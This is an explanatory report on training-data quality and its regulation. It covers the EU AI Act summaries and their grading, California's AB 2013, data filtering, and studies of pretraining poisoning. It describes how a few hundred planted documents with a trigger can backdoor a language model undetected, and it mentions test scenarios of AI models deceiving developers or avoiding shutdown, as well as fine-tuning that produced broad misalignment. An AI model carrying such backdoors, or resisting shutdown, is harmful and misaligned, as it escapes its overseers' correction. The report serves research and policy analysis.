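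The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random in the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

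The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of the results. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. That model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the clean text did not noticeably protect it.

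The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chatbots to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

The results have limits. Gibberish output is easy to produce and does little damage, and the pretraining experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, while Olmo's has 23 times as many, so applying the figure of 250 to current models is an extrapolation. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the filters. Many filters catch random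 gibberish, although fluent text with a hidden purpose would be much harder to spot.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in pretraining survived three kinds of clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This result came from the more effective of two designs for the planted text, and the other left a much weaker backdoor. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the planted output without the trigger, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. But the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

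*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for planted opinions, which need no trigger. When comments promoting one of two rivals made up 0.1% of training tokens, a very small model's preference for that rival rose from 55.3% to 73.9%. About 40% of the increase remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the increase remained.

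The Chinese sampling tests would be almost useless for detecting 250 planted documents among 10 billion. A manual sample of 4,000 would contain an average of 4,000 × 250 / 10 billion, or 0.0001, planted documents, so only about one sample in 10,000 would include any. For a 95% chance of catching even one, people would have to read 120 million documents. The automated test samples a tenth of the corpus, which should contain about 25 of the 250, but the software would still have to recognise them. Even then, 25 documents would barely affect the result, because the test allows 2% of the sample, or 20 million documents, to be unacceptable.

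The standards address this threat separately, but not very firmly. The data standard recommends that providers look for planted data and repair or remove it, but makes this an optional part of the assessment. The service standard requires regular checks of the model itself for backdoors. Assessors look for a plan and records of the checks, but the standard sets no method or pass mark. This omission is understandable, because Souly and colleagues could measure their backdoors only by typing in a trigger they had chosen themselves, which a provider would have to guess.

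A percentage is much more informative about ordinary bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training data, ε, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, so it grew with the share. In a simple smooth model, *a* would be 2, and halving the bad share would cut the damage to a quarter. In the experiments, *a* was not a whole number, and both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length. A limit such as 5% therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of quality, but lowering the share of this kind of bad text should still help.

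A European authority could use China's sampling method without adopting its list of risks. It might ask a developer to have people read 4,000 documents in each of the EU's 24 official languages and count those with broken text or the wrong language label. At a minute per document, this would take 1,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Separate counts would reveal a high error rate in the Estonian text, for example, even if the English text were clean.

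## What model providers must document and what they have published

Chapter V of the AI Act requires model providers to describe their training data but sets no standard that the data must meet, so a provider can comply by accurately describing a bad corpus. An authority that wanted to read 4,000 training documents in each EU language would struggle to find a right to them in the chapter.

### The four duties in Article 53

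| Provision | What the model provider must do | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested | The AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give information to companies that build on the model | Those companies |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs | Nobody outside, unless the provider publishes it |
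| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content | Everyone |

The technical documentation must cover the items listed in Annex XI, such as where the data came from, how it was curated, and the measures for detecting unsuitable sources and biases. A developer meets this duty if it runs one weak bias check and describes it honestly, and it can probably also comply by reporting that it ran no check.

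Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can use its Model Documentation Form. The form has fields for the Annex XI items and marks which answers go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to downstream providers. xAI did not sign the chapter containing the form, so it must show compliance another way. Completed forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully developers fill them in.

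Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms. For most people, the summary is the only evidence the Act provides about a model's training data.

### The public summary, field by field

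The Commission published its template in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Model providers must use it and publish the completed summary by the time they put the model on the EU market. Under recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

The summary's main purpose is to help copyright holders and other people exercise their legal rights. The European Commission adds that it may also help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of the model's data and reduce discrimination. The hospital firm is one of those companies, and the last column below rates how much each field would help it judge the quality of a corpus.

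| Field | What the provider must give | Help in judging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data | Hardly any |
| Languages | A description, focusing on the EU's official languages | Some, on representativeness |
| Regional or demographic features | A description, if the information is readily available | Some, on representativeness |
| Latest collection date | Month and year | A little, on outdated text |
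| Large public data sets | Names and links | A lot, if someone has audited them |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of data | None |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names | A lot, on coverage |
| User data | Yes or no, and the services it came from | A little |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Some, since their mistakes may carry over |
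| Illegal content | A general description of the measures against it | Some |

The size bands are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard, July 2026) found SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The bands also cover the corpus as a whole, so they don't show how much of it is Estonian. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, criticises the Commission for accepting ranges instead of precise figures on size and composition.

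A named data set is more useful, because the firm can look for audits of it. If the summary lists mC4, the firm can read what volunteers found when they checked its smaller languages. But a provider has to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, and a separate Estonian collection of 12.6 billion could go unnamed even though the firm most needed to check it.

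The domain list could reveal the most about coverage. A provider ranks the domains it crawled by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large provider that crawled 20 million domains would list 2 million, and the firm could count the Estonian health sites among them or look for known content farms. But the list covers only pages that the provider crawled or had someone else crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public data set, so a provider that uses it has to name it but doesn't have to list its domains. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about how far the duty to list domains extends.

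The summary's field on illegal content covers measures such as keyword lists and classifiers, but the European Commission excludes "data selection practices", such as those meant to make a model more capable. A provider can therefore leave out quality classifiers like those the Olmo team used, which select the small fraction of the web a model trains on. The Commission also doesn't require providers to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

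Earlier proposals for documenting data were more demanding than the Commission's template. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set come with a document like the datasheet of an electronic component. Its creators would explain why they made the data set, how they collected and cleaned it, and what people should use it for. They would also state whether the data are a representative sample of something larger, whether any information is missing, and what errors or duplicates they know of. These questions closely match Article 10(3). The Commission's template has no question about errors or missing information, and the closest it comes to one about representativeness is its fields on languages and demographic features.

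Datasheets were designed for people who release a data set and want others to use it. Most model developers release only the model, and their record of voluntary documentation is poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 44.2% had a model card, the usual short description of a model.

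### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has graded the published summaries since January 2026, using a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed with support from Mozilla. The method splits the template into 242 metrics, each a check on one piece of information, so the provider's name and contact details count separately. The metrics include 46 on crawled data, 14 on user data and 30 on the document itself, such as whether a reader can find and navigate it.

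An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by the metric's importance. A second person then checks the scores. The metrics cover six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness determine the transparency grade, while accessibility and comprehension determine the usefulness grade. Blankvoort and colleagues treat optional fields as compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more, and leave out fields that don't apply.

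This is a careful way to grade a document, but it can't test whether the document is true, because nobody at the Lab can compare a closed model's summary with its corpus. A high score for correctness means only that evaluators found nothing wrong with the answers. The grades also don't measure the quality of the data, so a developer that trained only on the badly mislabelled collections in mC4 could get an A+ by naming and linking to them.

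Leaving out inapplicable fields also helps developers who use simple data sources. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little information, and got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness. The Apertus team ran no crawler of its own, so it had no domains to list. A company that crawls the web, licenses archives, collects user data and generates synthetic text can lose points on many more fields.

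### From five summaries to 80

In January 2026, five months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues found five summaries. Four came from small or open developers, and the Swiss team behind Apertus scored highest, with an A and an A+. The fifth was a file in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but lacked its title. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness.

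OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published nothing that the team could find. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* made the same complaint about GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 in December 2025. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) argued that if small teams could write a good summary, well-funded companies certainly could. This is fair about effort, but a small team with an open corpus also has much less to hide.

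Providers published many of the missing summaries just before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the company released the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and believed 20 were missing. The typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By early December, the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of which evaluators had graded. It also listed 46 models whose summaries the Lab judged to be missing. The table compares four open developers with three of the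 largest companies.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |

The gap is too large for the scoring rules to explain. It depends on whether a developer is open about its data. Releasing a model doesn't guarantee a good grade. DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone download its models but got a D+ on both measures. A commercial company can also do well. Aleph Alpha did badly in the Stanford team's 2023 grading, but its model Kolibri-1 now has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

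The Lab's count of 46 missing summaries is preliminary, and providers could dispute some of them. One summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each, and OpenAI and Google appear to apply this rule broadly. The Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and plans to treat the two as separate models. The Lab may also have missed some summaries. Maynard points out that there is no register of them, and the Lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

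### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The answers in the summaries for two recent models show why the grades for usefulness are low. The summaries are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text size | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
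| Languages | Strong in English, with "substantial representation across EU official languages" | Seven examples, three of them official EU languages |
| Large public data sets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed data sets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Crawled domains | Kinds of site, such as patent and legal resources | Kinds of site, and address endings such as .com |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | From users who send feedback or agree, and from employees |
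| Models behind synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed others | None named |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

A hospital firm that wanted to use GPT-6 Astra in Estonia would learn that the corpus contains a substantial amount of text in EU languages, but could not tell whether it contains a billion tokens of Estonian or a hundred billion. Anthropic's list of example languages includes Basque, Breton and Korean but not Estonian.

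Neither company lists any domains, although the template requires it. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that did. Providers also tend to name Common Crawl without stating which of its dated snapshots they used, so nobody can look up the pages. The Lab also noticed vague wording. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, without confirming that it did. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although LAION's experience suggests that any developer of image models should expect to find some in its data.

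Some of OpenAI's answers are confusing. It gives March 2013 as the start of its own crawling, but the company was founded in December 2015, so that date must cover pages that someone else collected. It also ticks "no" for training on users' interactions with the model and "yes" for interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT. This is probably because nobody had yet used GPT-6 Astra itself, but a ChatGPT user who read only the "no" could easily be misled.

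The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) page scores Anthropic's summary at 90% for transparency on data processing but only 36% on public data sets. Usefulness is lowest for crawled data, at 24%. Public data sets and crawled data, the two fields that would help most in judging quality, are therefore among the weakest in the summary.

### Trade secrets and the companies' replies

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A company may spend a lot of money finding out which sources help its model and in what proportions. The Olmo team, for example, trained many tiny models to choose its data mix. If a company published its results, competitors could use them for free and would have less reason to do such work themselves.

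The European Commission accepted most of this argument when it wrote the template. The template asks for less detail about licensed data, because the rights holders already know about the deals, and lets providers describe private data sets in general terms unless their use is publicly known. It also lets providers keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". A provider that leaves out the domain list is therefore asking for more trade secret protection than the Commission has already given.

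The argument is also weaker for some details than for others. The proportions of a data mix are valuable to a competitor. A list of domains is less valuable, since rivals crawl much of the same web and website owners can see a crawler's visits in their own records. Error rates would reveal the least. A competitor could do very little by knowing that 8% of a developer's Estonian documents contained broken text. That figure would be very useful to the hospital firm, but the template doesn't require it.

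Developers may also publish thin summaries to limit their legal risk. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a company that discloses more exposes itself to copyright and privacy claims, which can cost much more than a penalty for disclosing too little. The Lab noted in August that many sources involved in lawsuits over AI training are absent from the summaries, which is consistent with this motive.

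The companies have said little in reply to their critics. Blankvoort and colleagues report that journalists at Euractiv asked in January, when the template was about six months old, why there were no summaries. Google and OpenAI answered that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond.

Maynard offers a more sympathetic explanation. Older models don't need a summary until August 2027, so he thinks a list of who had published mostly showed who had released a model recently. This explains some of the summaries missing in early 2026, but not those for models such as GPT-5.2, whose summary was due on the day of its release.

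### Enforcement since August 2026

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three main powers that the AI Office now has over model providers: demanding documentation, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. The Commission can also fine providers, up to the same general maximum as for high-risk systems.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra obligations. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream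 providers. The hospital firm could use the channel for downstream providers if its supplier refused to give it information.

The Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor their models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These included companies that had not published a training data summary and companies that had ignored informal questions about copyright.

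The first requests therefore dealt with training data as a copyright matter. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the AI Office asked whether any provider's data were accurate, representative or biased. It could ask for the bias measures in Annex XI at any time, and may have done so in private. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the Office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Those incidents are likely to take up much of its attention.

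The number of known summaries doubled between August and December. Enforcement probably contributed, since ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek joined a list on which MiniMax had been the only Chinese company. New models account for some of the increase. Of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade, 12 are Microsoft's, including several for old models such as Phi-1, whose summaries were not due until 2027.

There is much less evidence that enforcement has made the summaries more detailed. OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began and got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, the same grades as for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's transparency grade rose from C to C+ with Claude Haiku 5.5, but its usefulness grade stayed at D+.

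According to the European Commission, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data. Shen and colleagues compare this kind of regime with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for documenting AI. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agencies responsible later gave up verifying labels this way, even though food is far easier to test than a training corpus.

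### California's AB 2013

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the data sets
- how the data sets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
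- whether the data include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Two of these requirements come closer to Article 10 than anything in the Commission's template. A developer in California must explain how its data serves a purpose, which resembles the European criterion of relevance, and describe how it cleaned the data. But the developer of a general chatbot can state the purpose as helping people with a wide range of tasks, and almost any web page serves that purpose.

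AB 2013 has no template, so each company chooses its own format and level of detail. The first statements, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were short and general. xAI sued California in late December 2025, before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. The trade-secret claim looks hard to win, since a developer can answer most items in one sentence and doesn't have to disclose proportions or domain names.

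Shen and colleagues find the law's enforcement much weaker than Europe's. The statute doesn't assign any agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably act under the state's general unfair competition law, where the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs cannot claim those penalties, and they must show that they lost money because a developer failed to disclose something, which is harder than showing that the developer used their work. A copyright owner would usually do better to sue over the copying itself.

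### How much access each goal needs

Europe and California both rely on descriptions of training data, which serve only some goals. Shen and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to training data. At the first and lowest level, the developer describes the data and where they came from. The second is a *membership query*, which lets someone submit a document, such as a web page, and find out whether the corpus contains it. The third is access to a sample or other part of the data, and the fourth is access to the complete data set. The table gives the lowest level that would serve each of several goals, and its last column compares this with what the two laws provide to the public.

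| Goal | Lowest level that would serve it | Do the laws provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a corpus contains personal data | Description | Yes in California, partly in the EU |
| Learn what the developer did to improve quality | Description | Yes in California; in the EU only authorities and downstream providers |
| Find out whether a particular person or book is in the corpus | Membership query | No |
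| Find leaked test questions | Membership query | No |
| Judge whether the data are representative | A large random sample or the complete data | No |

Judging representativeness, one of Article 10's central criteria, therefore requires far more access to training data than either law gives. Even a summary graded A+ would not let the hospital firm judge representativeness unless the developer had also released its corpus, as Olmo's developers have.

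The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they crawled a particular domain and trained on protected works from it. This is a small step towards membership queries, since the recommendation is voluntary and covers domains rather than individual documents. Even if a provider answers "no", its corpus may still contain copies republished elsewhere.

People cannot reliably find out what a model was trained on by querying it. A model may never reproduce a page it was trained on, and Shen and colleagues cite work in which models reproduced word for word passages that were not in their training data. Outsiders have even more difficulty finding out whether developers bought their data fairly or obtained consent.

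To let others check the quality criteria, providers could share a random sample, such as the 4,000 documents per language suggested earlier. This would be the least burdensome useful step, and it would not reveal the whole corpus. The AI Office can already request additional information it needs to assess compliance with Chapter V. But that chapter contains no duty on data quality, so the Office would have difficulty showing that it needed a sample to assess compliance.

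A developer could also cheat on a sample by handing over only its cleanest documents. To prevent this, the developer could first submit a hash of its full list of documents, and the authority would then choose entries at random. Any later swap would change the hash. The authority would still have to check that the model had trained on the listed corpus. Shen and colleagues describe one way to do this, which compares how well the model predicts the sampled text with how well it predicts text from outside the corpus. Proving that the developer left nothing off the list is much harder, because the authority would have to guess what was missing before it could test for it.

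## Whether better data make models behave better

Even if an authority could prove which documents a developer had used, that would do little for a nurse whose CV the system sorts unless those documents affect how the system treats her. Shen and colleagues describe the aim of data quality laws as reducing the harm or discrimination that users experience. The quality criteria in these laws serve that aim only if changing the training data changes how the finished system behaves, and if data that are more relevant, representative, complete and free of errors make it behave better.

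AI researchers have long assumed that better data make models behave better. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxic text in web data and argued that it probably let language models produce toxic language even without provocation. Further training on cleaner text reduced this unprovoked toxicity, but the models could still produce abuse in response to some prompts.

The best test is to train two models that differ only in their data. This is expensive, so most researchers have used models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Their experiments give strong evidence that data shape behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the changes to data required by the legal criteria are the ones that improve it.

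### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the main corpus, and they repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was removed. They then tested the models with a public set of questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than guessing on a version of the test that keeps a model from comparing the possible answers, and filtering barely changed their general knowledge and reasoning.

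The team also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models in which the team had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search might bypass the filter.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 percentage points above guessing, or a third. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

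A filter's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how well it works on training data. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that best recognised harmful text in a set of labelled examples needed too much computing power to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents flagged by a less demanding classifier. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic examples they had used to compare the classifiers.

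Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens from training data with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by working out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing medical tokens was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

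This model would be unsuitable for a hospital. It scored close to guessing on medical exam questions, and models trained on filtered data sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease. The medical text that the filter removed may have been accurate, however. Such filtering makes a model safer by making its training data less complete, so Article 10(3) doesn't require it, and a provider of a medical system might breach the article by doing it.

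It is also unclear how long filtering keeps a model ignorant. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after training on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as 125 CVs. Actively suppressing the knowledge during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 305 million may be higher partly because they used a different measure, since a model can probably learn to predict the style of medical papers before it can answer questions about them. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that people could reverse filtering with fairly little effort in models trained on proteins instead of words.

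Developers of commercial models publish too little to show whether better data make their models behave better. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss (Fortune, 2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one kind of filtering ineffective for that model, and notes that developers often don't report how much data they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but its section on safety filtering gives no amounts and no comparison with an unfiltered model. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

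*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that filtering methods can also remove a historical event or a political viewpoint, and that a model cannot supply information missing from its pretraining unless someone provides it later. China's content rules show that such removal is a practical concern.

### Adding text that teaches good behaviour

Removing harmful text seems to work less well when the aim is to change what a model is willing to do. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then gave every model safety training, followed by a short course of harmless training on mathematics problems, and counted how many harmful requests succeeded.

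| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The cleanest corpus produced the least safe model. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The improvements came from text that AI models had written to explain dangers, refuse requests or teach ethics. The quality criteria give a provider no reason to add such text, because a corpus can be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors without it.

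Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether training data about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their baseline started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the corpus, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was harmful, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The team based the added documents on one set of questions and held out another set.

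| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, questions behind the added documents | Harmful choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The team then gave all four models the same post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the harmful action on 34% of the first set of questions, while the model with added good behaviour chose it on 9%. The model with added bad behaviour also did better than the baseline at this stage, which is hard to explain with a simple theory that bad data make bad models. The experiment has clear limits. Choosing between two written answers is much easier than acting well in a long task, the team had the resources for only one training run per corpus, and the post-training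 did not include reinforcement learning.

Both experiments suggest that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones. They also show that the word "errors" does little to identify the data that make a model behave worse. The text about AI in an ordinary corpus includes novels about murderous computers and serious research on how AI could go wrong. Training on that research could make a model behave worse even if the developer had verified every sentence of it.

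### Toxic text and unsafe images

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on offensive text can make a model easier to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter versions of Olmo on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and, for some versions, added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one test before and after different corrections.

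| Correction | No forum posts | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on examples of good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The forum posts made the uncorrected model more toxic but made most corrections more effective. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other ideas, so a correction can suppress it with less damage. The benefit peaked when the posts made up around 10% of the training data, then shrank. A corpus with that many abusive posts would fail China's 96% test, even though it produced the less toxic model after correction.

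These results seem to conflict with the success of filtering weapons text. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible hypothesis that would explain why some filters can make a model safer and others can make it less safe. Knowledge such as how a virus spreads is precise and comes from relatively few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Tendencies such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests don't need precise knowledge, and a model may have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

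For image generation, however, cleaner data did produce safer results. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images and tested it mainly with prompts meant to provoke unsafe output. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the generated images were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were.

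Friedrich and colleagues call the middle result a 17-fold amplification of the unsafe share. That overstates the effect of the unsafe training images, since the generator produced most of the unsafe pictures even without training on any. After every image flagged by any of four classifiers was removed from the training data, 13.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe. The share of unsafe images in the training data also mattered more than their number, unlike with planted documents.

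Cleaning matters less for a model's general ability than developers long assumed, at least when compute is plentiful. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training steps, the models trained on the unfiltered text predicted text best. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved some of them. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text might not give better results until training uses about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, 100,000 times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Their experiments also do not show whether models trained on unfiltered text would be safe.

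### Small data sets with broad effects

Fine-tuning experiments show how much a data set as small as the hospital firm's can affect a model's behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on answers that contained computer code with security flaws. The chatbots then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to code. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did flawed code presented as teaching material.

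A search for errors would find flaws in both data sets, but only one set damaged the model, because its context presented the flaws as good answers. This fits the narrower definition, under which a document contains an error if the corpus misstates what the document is.

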